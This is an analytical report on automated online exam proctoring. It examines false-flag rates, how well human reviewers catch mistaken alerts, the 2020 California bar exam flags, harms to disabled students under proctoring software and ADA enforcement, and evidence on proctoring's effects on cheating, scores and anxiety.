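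The 90% figure may not be typical, because Caveon sells a rival approach to exam security and the organizations it tested were clients who had asked for the exercise. Still, given the test-centre results, a university that drops automated proctoring because it misses most cheating shouldn't assume that a person in the room will catch it.

A more conclusive test would use a current commercial product to monitor large numbers of known cheaters and honest students under conditions close to a real exam. The Twente experiment had only six known cheaters. Tweissi and colleagues studied many more exams but had no known cheaters.

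### What a flag means in a group of 1,000

Suppose that 1,000 students take an exam, 5% of them cheat, and the software has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are slightly better than the 50% and 87.5% that the two stricter profiles achieved at Twente with hindsight.

Of 1,000 students, 50 cheat, and the software flags 25 of them. It also flags 95 (10%) of the 950 honest students. Of the 120 flags, 25 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 21%. The other 25 cheaters are among the 880 students the software doesn't flag.

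The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Share cheating | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 90% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 5% | 50% | 99% | 25 | about 10 | 72% |
| 1% | 50% | 90% | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% | 100 | 80 | 56% |

Cutting the share of honest students who are flagged from 10% to 1% improves the reliability of a flag much more than catching every cheater would, because honest students outnumber cheaters here by 19 to 1. A vendor that advertises only how much cheating its product detects has left out the rate of false flags, which is more important.

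Reviewing a fixed share of the class has the same problem. A teacher who always checks the 20% of students with the highest suspicion scores would review 200 recordings in this example, and 150 of them would be of honest students even if the ranking were perfect.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Vendors mainly respond to figures like these by saying that the software doesn't decide anything. Proctorio says that it is "NOT an automated decision-making tool" and that the exam administrator makes the final decision. If reviewers reliably threw out false flags, it wouldn't matter much that four in five were false, except for the extra work.

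The Twente reviewers reported that watching a whole recording was very boring and that it was hard to concentrate for long, and all of them switched to clicking through the moments Proctorio had highlighted. The footage was also sometimes inconclusive, because the camera showed only part of what the student was doing and room scans were often too blurry to be useful.

The reviewers also judged the students' demeanour poorly. They thought six students looked nervous, but none of the six was among the five whom the researchers had asked to act nervous. The honest student they suspected of cheating was one of those five. Both students they suspected, the cheater and the honest one, had restarted the test several times, which may have counted against them.

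The Duolingo English Test is a remote exam that people take to show universities how well they know English. Professional proctors review the recordings afterwards. In *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024), Duolingo researchers describe a tool meant to make this review easier. It plots where a test-taker seemed to be looking, and if the proctor selects a suspicious area of the plot, it marks every other moment when the person looked there. This is probably better than watching an hour of video, but it makes the proctor more dependent on the software's estimates of gaze.

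Duolingo has also run the most direct test of whether proctors catch false flags. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) planted fake alerts among the real ones. The alerts were for possible "copy-typing", which means transcribing text from somewhere else. Duolingo normally detects this with a model that analyses typing rhythm. The researchers estimate that, at the threshold used in the study, the model wrongly flags about 1% of people who aren't copy-typing.

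For each of two rounds, the researchers picked 170 sessions in which the model had raised no alert and proctors had found no misconduct. All the test-takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't hurt them. The proctors didn't know that any alerts were fake. They were supposed to look for independent evidence in the recording and reject the alert if they found none.

In the first round, in early 2025, proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then changed its guidelines, which had listed "irregular typing patterns" as evidence of copy-typing. This was nearly circular, since the alerts were about irregular typing. Duolingo removed that item, added the presence of an outside resource as evidence, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In the second round, in July 2025, proctors rejected 71%.

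They accepted the other 29%, even though both the software and earlier proctors had found nothing wrong in those sessions. Real false alerts may be harder to reject because something in the session triggered them.

The results also differed by the test-taker's nationality:

| Test-takers | Fake alerts rejected, old guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
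| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld about four in five fake alerts against Chinese test-takers and about one in three against the Western group. Each group had only 15 to 30 people per round, so these figures are imprecise. The gap between Chinese and Western test-takers was statistically significant in the first round, as was the gap between Indian and Western test-takers in the second. The two rounds used different sessions several months apart, so the guidelines may not explain all of the improvement.

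*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), an earlier study of the same test, suggests a reason for the gaps. It found that proctors were less likely to report rule violations by people of similar nationality to their own and more likely to report violations by others. Gender and age made no difference. In the experiment with fake alerts, 46% of the proctors were from the Americas, 24% from Europe and 13% from Asia, so Chinese and Indian test-takers would more often have had a proctor from another region.

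Belzak, Burstein and von Davier also found that decisions based on AI signals may be less prone to this bias than decisions based on human judgement alone, though they say this needs more research. The idea is plausible because a proctor who has to decide whether someone "looks suspicious" has more room for prejudice than one who has to check a specific claim. But the fake alerts were specific claims, and proctors still treated nationalities differently. AI signals may therefore reduce the bias, but they don't remove it, and any benefit probably depends on what the guidelines require the proctor to find.

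Duolingo reports that its proctors agreed more often about plagiarism than about whether someone was looking away too much. By one measure, disagreement about looking away fell by more than half as the company retrained proctors whose decisions were unusual and gave them more automated tools. About 90% of proctors agreed with the plagiarism detector when it found a match. That doesn't prove the matches were plagiarism, since proctors in the experiment with fake alerts sometimes agreed with software that was wrong. But a plagiarism match is easier to check than most alerts because the proctor can compare the two texts.

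In the Duolingo results, proctors also rejected 9% of real alerts under the old guidelines and 13% under the new ones. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since nobody knows which of the real alerts were right. We can combine these results with the example of 1,000 students if we assume that proctors treat the 25 correct and 95 false flags in the same way.

- Under the old guidelines, about 23 correct and 48 false flags survive review, so 32% of the accusations are right.
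- Under the new guidelines, about 22 correct and 28 false flags survive, so 44% are right.

Review roughly doubles the chance that a flagged student cheated, but more than half of the students accused would still be innocent. If the software had wrongly flagged only 1% of honest students, as Duolingo estimates for its typing model, about 89% of accusations would be correct under the new guidelines. These figures are rough because reviewers may handle other kinds of flags better or worse, but they suggest that review works best alongside accurate software and is a poor substitute for it.

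Duolingo's proctors are trained, have written guidelines and review sessions as their job. A lecturer with a class to teach usually has less training, less guidance and less time for review. The University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* warns staff that student movement can trigger "false flags" and recommends that departments have a policy for escalating them.

### The October 2020 bar exam in California

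California's first online bar exam, the test law graduates take to become lawyers, shows what happened to flags in a large real exam. It used software from ExamSoft, the maker of Examplify. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* gives most of the numbers.

| Stage | People | Share of all test-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
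| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 36% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation upheld by January 8, 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

Six more cases were pending at that point. The State Bar had dropped 379 of the 432 notices and upheld violations against about 1.5% of the people initially flagged.

Even that figure overstates how often a flag identified a cheater. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Tax (*California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test*, 2021) that the 47 cases included leaving the camera's view and having an electronic device, food or drink in the room. Some of those people may have been cheating, but a person can break the rule about drinks without gaining an advantage.

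The other 98.5%, more than 3,100 people, came under suspicion without a proven violation. They may not all have been innocent, because the State Bar upheld a notice only if it found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, and a skilled cheater might not leave any on the recording. The numbers also don't show how many cheaters the software never flagged.

According to Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*, ExamSoft's process included a human proctor who separately reviewed recordings before the state bar did its own review. If so, the numbers also don't reflect the software's output alone, and more than a third of the state's test-takers were still flagged after the vendor's human check.

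The State Bar said that staff reviewed the flagged videos before it sent notices, and that managers later reviewed the videos that had led to notices. But Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the recipients, told ABA Journal that the notices had gone out "without humans reviewing the flagged files", to speed things up. The drop from 3,190 to 432 suggests that someone or something filtered the flags, but managers did not uphold 88% of the notices.

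A notice already had consequences for the people who received it, although the State Bar stressed that it was "not a finding of a violation", according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. The notices cited things like eyes intermittently out of view or audio that hadn't worked, and many applicants said they had seen no sign of a problem during the exam. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that people had to respond before they could see the video. Those who contested a flag would have their scores withheld in the meantime and couldn't reapply for a later exam.

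Other states that held online bar exams that month took action against far fewer people. New York had 5,150 remote test-takers and investigated 13, or 0.25%. Texas had 1,116 and sent fewer than 20 notices. Florida wouldn't give a number but called it relatively small, and said staff had reviewed every video the vendor flagged.

California's law graduates are unlikely to have been so much less honest. Each state set its own rules, and ExamSoft told ABA Journal that it "never sets rules regarding what constitutes a violation". Greg Sarab, who runs a competing exam-software company, suggested that some states ignored harmless behaviour, such as a glance away from the screen, while others sent notices for it. New York didn't disclose how many people the software initially flagged, so the comparison can't separate the effects of stricter flagging and stricter review. Either way, a test-taker's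 chance of being accused depended heavily on which state gave the exam.

### How many flags anyone looks at

California reviewed its flags, but in ordinary university courses the recordings go to lecturers, who often don't watch them. When ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling proctoring without human proctors, it reported that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged. It also cited a University of Iowa audit, which found that faculty had reviewed 14%.

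ProctorU belongs to Meazure Learning, which sells live proctoring and so has an interest in showing that cheaper, automated services don't work. The Iowa audit is some reassurance, since it came from a customer and gave a similar result. Meazure Learning's *Is Your Institution’s Security an Illusion?* gives later figures for "pop-in" proctoring, in which software watches the exam and a person occasionally joins. The software flagged about 50% of sessions, a person later reviewed only 10% of those, or about 5% of all sessions, and proctors joined about 2.5% of exams live.

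The company's estimates of how long review takes vary a lot. In 2021, ProctorU said reviewing a 60-minute exam for 150 students could take nine hours, or less than four minutes per student. Meazure later gave an average of 47 minutes per exam, or 78 hours for 100 exams. The lower estimate is probably for teachers who look only at the highlights, and the higher one for teachers who watch almost everything. Even nine hours is a lot to add to marking, and 78 is unrealistic for most lecturers.

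ProctorU had its own staff review flagged incidents before faculty did. Its chief executive at the time wrote in *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn't work* (McFarland, 2021) that this left faculty with 85% fewer incidents to review. California's first round of review cut its flags by 86%. A large cut makes the teacher's job manageable, but it doesn't show that the discarded flags were false or that the remaining ones are true. In California, most of the notices that remained after the first round were later not upheld.

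Meazure claims in *What Human Proctors Offer That Software Can't*, updated in April 2026, that up to 30% of flags from automated or pop-in proctoring are false positives. This newer claim is harder to believe, because it would make at least 70% of flags correct, far more than in California. It is also unclear how anyone could know this if people review only a tenth of the flags. The claim makes more sense if a flag counts as correct whenever the software detected a real noise or second screen, whether or not the student was cheating.

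The low review rates undermine the vendors' argument that a person always decides. EFF objected that companies can't advertise how well their tools detect cheating and then blame schools when something goes wrong. Schools share the responsibility because they buy a product that needs hours of checking and often don't set aside the time.

When nobody opens a flagged recording, a cheater gets away with it, and an honest student usually comes to no harm. Honest students are at greater risk when a teacher acts on the score without watching the recording, or watches it expecting to find cheating. The review rates from ProctorU and Iowa don't show how often either happens.

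## Students with disabilities under automated proctoring

Proctoring software mostly looks for behaviour that is unusual in an exam, such as turning away, talking or getting up, and rarely detects cheating directly. Many disabled students do these things because of their condition, or because they are using an accommodation, a change to the exam arrangements that lets them show what they know. On a webcam, a tic can look much like a glance at hidden notes. Products that also compare students with the rest of the class, such as Proctorio, further disadvantage anyone who types, scrolls or takes breaks differently.

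A flag against one of these students would also be less likely to be right. In the earlier example of 1,000 students, 21% of flags were right when the software had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose the specificity falls to 60% for students with a certain condition because their ordinary movements often trigger flags. If they cheat as rarely as everyone else, only about 6% of the flags against them would be right.

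### How ordinary needs turn into flags

Honorlock combines automatic flags with live proctors who can join a session. The University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts* lists what the flags and the proctors each report, and other universities' accessibility guides describe where disabled students have problems.

Honorlock flags a face that leaves the frame or is partly covered. A tic that jerks the head aside could trigger a flag, as could repeatedly raising a hand to the mouth. Insight Into Diversity's *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology* adds to these examples fidgeting and physical disabilities that make it hard to sit still for long.

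Products differ in whether they flag students for looking away. Florida's list contains no flag for gaze, while Proctorio measures head and eye movement. Students at Miami University in Ohio said Proctorio often flagged people with ADHD for looking away, according to Truthout's *Surveillance Tech Is Wrongly Accusing Disabled Students of Cheating on Tests*. Nobody seems to have checked their accounts against the university's records.

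Some students need to read questions aloud or dictate their answers, but Honorlock can flag a single voice and save a transcript of the words. Text-to-speech software could also set off the audio flags. Headphones would keep its sound away from the microphone, but Honorlock's proctors treat headphones as a medium risk.

Honorlock blocks certain key combinations, and a student who tries one gets a blurred screen and a flag. Screen readers and magnifiers rely on keyboard shortcuts, and Ohio State University's *Accessibility in Honorlock* warns that the blocking may affect those shortcuts.

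Medical equipment causes a different problem, because exam rules often require an empty desk. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's guide *Honorlock*, updated in December 2025, points out that this rule conflicts with permission to keep medication or a medical device within reach. If a student leaves their seat to use the device, the instructor may get a notice that reads "Face not clearly visible". A student who checks their blood sugar on a phone could also alarm a proctor, because Honorlock classes the use of a second device as high risk.

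A bathroom break can produce the same notice. Wisconsin knows of no automated or human service that can monitor a student during one, so the university has to either trust the student or refuse the break. Live proctors sometimes refuse breaks even when the student has permission. Courtney Bergan, who has PTSD, low vision and Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, had approval for breaks during the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Her remote proctor told her she couldn't use the restroom and had to take her medication on camera, according to Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage*.

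A student who can't lift a laptop can click through Honorlock's room scan without moving it, but the poor scan creates a flag before the first question. Blind students get no sound to confirm that the ID check or the room scan has worked. In its material for universities, Honorlock (2026) describes the product as fully compliant with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and "VPAT-certified". A VPAT is a form on which vendors usually assess their own product's accessibility, so it offers limited reassurance. Still, Ohio State expects that most disabled students can take an Honorlock exam "with sufficient planning and preparation".

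### Interviews with sixteen students

The most detailed evidence on how disabled students experience automated proctoring comes from interviews with 16 adults at American colleges and universities, reported in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025). All had official exam accommodations and had taken a proctored exam in the previous two years. The researchers recruited five at their own university and the rest through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Fifteen reported a mental-health or psychological disability, seven a learning disability such as dyslexia or ADHD, and seven a physical disability. Three had lost some or all of their sight.

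The interviews took an hour over Zoom. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, discussed the labels and grouped them into themes. In this method, reflexive thematic analysis, the researchers' interpretation is part of the work, and they don't present the results as an objective measurement.

The first theme is a cycle of anxiety. Students felt watched, worried that they would look like they were cheating, and tried to control their movements, which distracted them from the exam and made them more anxious. One student with ADHD described trying to stay still while her hands flapped and her feet moved. Another put up a sign to remind herself not to bite her nails. She once needed to change a wet diaper during an exam, couldn't find a way to reach the proctor, and finished without changing. Seven of the 16 students said being watched or controlling their movements hurt their focus.

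One woman's exam session ended partway through because she reached the limit on flags. She attributed the flags to clicking on her screen magnifier and leaning in to see better. When she explained this, the live proctor said they were following procedure. She retook the exam with a more lenient proctor and got fewer flags, so at least part of the problem was how people applied the rules.

The second theme is compromise. Most participants understood why colleges want to prevent cheating, and several had got used to monitoring or could forget about it. One compared being monitored to a deal he had agreed to. Others said the systems interfered with their accommodations by cutting off their extra time or making them ask again before every exam.

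Privacy is the third theme. Fourteen participants named something they didn't want to share, most often the inside of their home. Many didn't know what the software recorded or whether anyone was watching. A blind student at a testing centre couldn't tell whether the room had cameras.

Kwapisz and colleagues make three sets of design proposals:

- Tell students what the system records, with a short label like the one on food packaging and signals that blind students can also notice, and ask for consent. Use proctoring only where the exam calls for it.
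- Build calming routines or meditation into the software.
- Design for accessibility and privacy from the start, so that the software works with assistive tools and students can communicate their needs.

They didn't test any of these. The last would reduce wrongful flags the most, because it deals with their causes. A breathing exercise may help a nervous student, but it won't stop the software from flagging a tic. Consent would also require a real alternative to the proctored exam, which participants said they didn't have.

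Interviews like these can show that a kind of harm happens and how it comes about, but not how often. They can also reveal harms that a flag log would never contain, such as the student who didn't change. The study had no comparison group of students without disabilities, and people with bad experiences may have been more eager to take part. The woman with the magnifier believed that she got more flags than her classmates, but she based this only on talking to them. The study also covers lockdown browsers and live proctors, so not every problem in it came from automated flagging. Kwapisz and colleagues write that proctoring technology unfairly flags disabled students, but they mostly cite individual cases from the press and arguments about how the products work.

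### The missing flag rate

There doesn't seem to be any published comparison of flag rates for students with and without disabilities. The rates probably differ for at least some conditions because of how the software works, but the size of the difference is unknown.

The Louisville researchers could measure disparities in flagging by race, skin tone and sex because they had students' photographs and self-reported race and sex. Disability is harder to study this way. Many disabilities are invisible, disability offices keep their records confidential, and some students never register. Students with the most serious problems may also be missing from the data because their instructors turn proctoring off for them. Students who sit rigidly still to avoid flags will look unaffected in a flag count.

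The groups of students with a particular condition are also small. According to Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, at least one in five UK domestic students report a disability, but the category covers dyslexia, deafness, diabetes and many other conditions. A deaf student may get no extra flags while a student with severe tics gets dozens, and an average over both would hide the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a condition doubles the share of students flagged from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 students with the condition and 200 without it, and few universities have 200 students with tics in proctored exams.

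A university could produce much better evidence than is currently available. Its disability office could match proctoring flags to types of accommodation, remove students' names, and compare the flags of students who sat the same exam. Several universities that use the same product could pool their results.

### What an accommodation changes

Students at American colleges have to start the process of getting disability accommodations themselves (Hamblet, 2026, *Getting and Using Disability Accommodations in College*). They typically give the disability office evidence of their condition. At Wisconsin, instructors then receive a letter listing the accommodations.

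The proctoring company needs to know the student's accommodation but not the diagnosis. In *How to Set Up an Accommodation*, SmarterServices asks instructors only for a clear description of what the student needs. In Honorlock, the instructor types a note such as "Jane Smith is allowed a 5-minute restroom break", according to Seton Hall University's *Honorlock and Canvas*. Only Honorlock's proctors and support staff can see the note, so the instructor has to tell the student what it covers, and the student may have to raise it with support during the exam. Some notes also hint at a condition without naming it. For example, permission to use a screen reader suggests a visual impairment or a reading disability.

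The accommodation note doesn't change what the software flags. Ohio State warns that Honorlock can't exempt one student from an exam's settings and may flag behaviour the student has permission for. A permitted restroom break is still flagged as a missing face, and a person has to connect that flag with the note. If a student can't use a camera, the instructor can give them a code that bypasses proctoring or set up a separate exam without the camera features.

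In *Encouraging accommodations and empathy*, Proctorio promises settings that can meet requests "on a per-user basis". Two guides for instructors, one from Vanderbilt University and one titled *Disable Proctorio for a Student with Accommodations*, show how to turn Proctorio off entirely for one student. Vanderbilt's instructors had to repeat this for every quiz. Since Proctorio recalculates its scores when someone changes a weight, a teacher could in principle set the weight for head and eye movement to zero after the exam and see what a student's score would have been without it. The teacher would need to know about both the disability and the setting.

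Students with disabilities often have to choose between no automated monitoring and full monitoring with a promise that someone will disregard certain flags. That promise depends on human review. Ohio State tells instructors to watch the entire recording and to assure students that flags for approved behaviour won't count against them. But judging by ProctorU's figures, most flagged sessions go unreviewed.

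### Duties under American disability law

The ADA requires private organizations that run exams for admission, licensing or certification to make sure the results reflect a person's aptitude or achievement and not their impairment, unless the exam is meant to test the impaired skill. They must also limit their requests for medical documentation, give considerable weight to accommodations the person has had before, and answer accommodation requests in time. Ordinary university exams fall under broader duties not to discriminate. The ADA covers state universities under Title II and most private ones under Title III, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers any institution that takes federal money.

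The clearest enforcement case involving remote proctoring is the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2022 settlement with Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test. The *Settlement Agreement Between the United States of America and Educational Testing Service* describes nine complainants. Most had trouble getting ETS to approve accommodations, but two had problems with the at-home test.

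One test taker, who has ADHD, had approval for extra breaks. When he took one, the proctoring service closed his exam. He spent several hours with technical support before he could return, and then skipped his remaining extra breaks for fear it would happen again. Another, who is visually impaired, wanted to use his own magnifying device. ETS told him he could use only magnification software at home, and when the software didn't work on his computer, he couldn't take the test.

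The government concluded that ProctorU, which administered the tests, had failed in specific cases to provide accommodations that ETS had approved. ETS denied violating the ADA. It agreed to offer at home whatever accommodations it would offer at a test centre, unless it could show that this would fundamentally alter what the exam measures or impose an undue burden. It also had to tell the proctoring service which accommodations it had approved, require the service to train its proctors, and name a contact test-takers could reach during the exam. The two home test-takers were due $2,500 each, and the agreement was to run for three years.

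These terms, especially the requirement for a contact, would have helped several of the students whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed. But the case was about proctors who didn't know of an accommodation or didn't honour it, so it leaves open whether a university discriminates when its software repeatedly flags a student for a tic. A student would have a stronger claim if the flags ended the exam or lowered the grade than if an instructor dismissed them all.

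A 2024 rule also requires state universities' websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 AA, a standard for things like colour contrast and keyboard navigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the compliance date for larger public bodies from April 2026 to April 2027. University of Arizona (2026) tells its staff that existing ADA duties still apply in the meantime and that third-party tools should keep moving towards accessible design. The standard could fix some of the barriers that Ohio State lists, but it does not govern which movements count as suspicious.

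### When the home exam is the accommodation

For some disabled students, a return to the exam hall would be worse than proctoring at home. Healthy Debate's *‘Foolproof’ exam software creating barriers for students with disabilities* (2021) notes that some students found exams at home less stressful than three hours in a crowded gymnasium. A participant in the study by Kwapisz and colleagues took a quiz from her hospital bed and said that students like her used to miss so much that they might have to drop out. She was also the student who couldn't reach a proctor when she needed to change.

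Morgan warns that universities worried about AI may make a similar mistake by moving quickly back to closed-book and oral exams. British universities have to plan for disabled students before any of them asks for an adjustment. In 2024 the High Court upheld a finding that the University of Bristol had a duty to adjust its oral assessments for a physics student. The same reasoning could apply to a blanket ban on remote exams, but it doesn't require universities to use automated proctoring. They could instead offer coursework or a live proctor who knows the student's accommodations.

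The LSAT is an early example of an exam that has made remote testing the exception. Since August 2026, almost everyone has had to take its multiple-choice section at a test centre. Under LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions*, a few groups can still test at home, including people whose disability accommodations require it, and LSAC acknowledges that some medical needs make testing at a centre impossible. Disabled people will probably make up a much larger share of home test-takers than before, so a proctoring system that works badly for them would fail many of its users.

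## What proctoring does to cheating, scores and anxiety

When a university starts recording online exams by webcam, average scores usually fall. The drop alone doesn't show whether the scores have become more accurate, as they would if students who would have looked up answers stopped doing so, or less accurate because honest students feel nervous and distracted and do worse.

### How far scores fall

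Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, studied an institution that introduced Respondus Monitor in 2018 for exams in two online courses, microeconomics and the geography of North America. They compared 648 students from before and after the change. The courses otherwise stayed much the same. Average scores were 18.6 percentage points lower with webcam monitoring in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography, according to Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*.

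Dendir and Maxwell attribute the drop in scores to the webcam deterring cheating, but acknowledge that the stress of being recorded could explain part of it. The students before and after the change were also different, so a weaker second group could also have contributed.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps. Bergmans and colleagues, who ran the Twente experiment, reviewed studies by Alessio, Hylton, Vazquez and their respective colleagues.

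| Researchers | Comparison | Unproctored scores higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Alessio and colleagues | Online medical terminology course, with and without online proctoring | 14% |
| Hylton and colleagues | Two groups, one with online proctoring | 3% |
| Vazquez and colleagues | Online economics course, with and without ProctorU | 5% on the first exam, 0.8% on the second |
| Vazquez and colleagues | Economics course on campus, with and without a live proctor | 11% on the first two exams, 15% on the third |

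Unproctored students also took longer, about twice as long in the first study and 30% longer in the second. Alessio and colleagues linked the extra time to cheating, while Hylton and colleagues attributed their small gap to anxiety among the proctored students. The extra time alone can't show whether students cheated, because a student at home may be searching for answers or taking a break.

Topaz and Bahl cite a meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues that combined 49 studies, mostly of ability tests, with more than 100,000 test-takers. Unproctored scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher on average, or 3 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15. The difference was concentrated in tasks whose answers are easy to find online. Nervousness about being proctored should lower scores on other tasks too, so this pattern points to cheating.

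Anxiety would also have to rise implausibly high to explain a drop as large as Dendir and Maxwell's. Among students in higher education, test anxiety correlates at about −0.24 with achievement test scores. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, a student one standard deviation more anxious than average would score about 3.6 points lower. To lower the class average by 15 points through anxiety alone, the webcam would have to raise students' anxiety by more than four standard deviations.

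This calculation is rough. As Topaz and Bahl point out, such correlations compare anxious students with calm ones and don't measure what happens when testing conditions change for a whole class. Software crashes and lost time could also lower scores. A drop of 3 points could easily be due to stress, but a drop of 15 points probably reflects a good deal of prevented cheating.

### Whether unproctored scores still rank students correctly

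Cheating could raise the average exam score and still leave the best students with the highest scores. In *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, Chan and Ahn (2023) tested this with data from spring 2020, when a large Midwestern university moved its teaching online halfway through the semester. Nearly 2,000 students in 18 courses took proctored exams in person before the move and unproctored exams online after it.

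In spring 2020, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.59, and the correlation was positive in every course. In semesters taught fully in person, scores from the first and second halves had a correlation of 0.74. Squaring these correlations shows that one set of scores accounted for about 35% of the variation in the other in spring 2020, and about 55% in the in-person semesters. In the nine courses with data from both kinds of semester, the gap between the correlations was smaller (0.63 against 0.74) and no longer statistically significant.

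Chan and Ahn also looked for signs of cheating. They assumed that students who had done badly in person would have the most reason to cheat online. If cheating worked, it should have raised these students' online scores the most and made in-person scores a poor predictor of online scores. They found no such pattern, and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or did little to raise scores. They acknowledged that their data would also be consistent with nearly everyone cheating.

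Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, objected that online scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher than in-person scores, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions. He took this as evidence of widespread cheating. In *Reply to Newton*, Chan and Ahn put the overall increase in exam scores at about 5% and offered other reasons for it. Five courses had moved towards multiple-choice questions, two had allowed notes, and eight had given students longer to take the exam, in some cases several days.

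These data don't rule out either side's explanation. If cheating added ten points to every student's score, the correlation wouldn't change, so a high correlation can't show that cheating was rare. Chan and Ahn argue that teachers can correct an inflated average by making the exam harder or changing the grade boundaries. That works if everyone gains about equally, but it penalizes honest students if only some of the class cheated.

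Chan and Ahn's data also predate ChatGPT. They suggested that cheating did little for unprepared students because they didn't know the material well enough to use a textbook or the internet during an exam. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* reports a similar result for AI. Two cohorts in a graduate statistics course could use AI tools in one of their two midterms, and scores improved only when students were adequately prepared. That was a single advanced course, though, and students need to contribute less as AI models improve.

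### What score data can prove now

In spring 2026, the Brown University economics professor Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a closed-book midterm to take at home on their honour, and they averaged 96 out of 100. After he announced a supervised, in-person final, 18 students dropped the course and nine skipped the exam. The 59 who took the final averaged 48.8, compared with 95.7 on their midterms. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission. Others blamed the lower scores on anxiety, a harder final or the loss of extra time.

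Topaz and Bahl tested these rival explanations by comparing each student's midterm and final scores. Anxiety or a harder exam should lower most scores by similar amounts, so the students who did best on the midterm should still tend to do best on the final. In simulated classes built on that assumption, scores on the two exams had a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, compared with 0.06 in the real class.

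They also ran a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the final scores among the students at random to see whether the real pairing stood out. It did not, although the test had a more than 90% chance of detecting a link as strong as the rival explanations predict.

Even if anxiety affected some students far more than others, that seems unlikely to explain the real class's results. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which each student's command of the subject changed by a different amount between the exams. Even when those changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, only 2 of 300 simulated classes looked like the real one. Close matches became common only when the two exams measured almost unrelated things.

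That could happen because the midterm answers weren't the students' own work, or because the final tested different material. The scores can't show which explanation is right, who cheated or how many did. They also exclude the 27 students who left, about 22 of whom had perfect midterm scores.

People supervised the final at Brown in person, so the case doesn't test webcams. But a university could use the same method to study its proctoring software if it kept each student's scores from a proctored and an unproctored exam on the same material. Most of the studies above compare two class averages, which would not be enough for this method.

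### How many students admit to cheating

Surveys don't require interpreting scores, but they depend on students telling the truth. *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams* (Newton and Essex, 2023) combined 19 studies with 4,672 participants. The share of students who admitted to cheating in an online exam was 29.9% before the pandemic and 54.7% during it.

Newton and Essex caution that both figures are probably too low, because nearly all the samples consisted of volunteers, and students who cheat seem less likely to volunteer for surveys or to answer honestly. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the earlier samples came mostly from American business students and the later ones from a wider range of countries and subjects. But in one study that surveyed the same students about both periods, the share who reported cheating rose from 28.4% to 58.4%.

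These figures count students who admitted to cheating at all, so the share who cheat in any one exam may be much lower. The review describes a 2014–15 attempt to measure that share directly. Researchers running an exam for an online course put the questions on a decoy website with a button to reveal the answers, and recorded which test-takers clicked it. From those clicks and a check for copied text, they estimated that about 30% cheated.

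### Anxiety under the webcam

*Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) surveyed 237 undergraduates who took exams through Proctorio at a public university in the American Midwest in autumn 2020. The students completed a nine-item questionnaire about their experience of proctoring, including whether they knew of wrongful flags and whether this had affected their later exams. They also completed a standard ten-item scale of general test anxiety.

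Most students agreed that proctored exams were more stressful. The more anxious students did slightly worse on all three midterms and the final, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.24. Worry about being flagged was almost unrelated to scores. The link between anxiety about proctoring and the final exam score was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for general test anxiety. They concluded that neither anxiety nor worry directly affected performance.

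The study is poorly suited to showing this, because every student was proctored. If the webcam lowered every score by five points, worry and scores could still be unrelated. The main analysis also used midterm scores to predict final scores, and students took the midterms under Proctorio too, so any harm that anxiety did to both would mostly disappear from the result. The students who answered the survey had also done better in the course than those who didn't, with 218 points out of 255 compared with 194.

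Only 155 students filled in the course evaluation, and 22 of them (14%) mentioned anxiety, worry or discomfort with Proctorio. Woldeab and Brothen give the 22 as 6.6% of the whole class and see no sign of widespread concern.

Anxiety, worry and Proctorio's suspicion scores did not differ reliably between white and non-white students, or between students whose parents had been to college and those whose parents hadn't. This doesn't contradict the Louisville results on skin tone. Louisville used a different product, and Woldeab and Brothen put all non-white students in one group, which could hide a problem that mainly affects people with dark skin.

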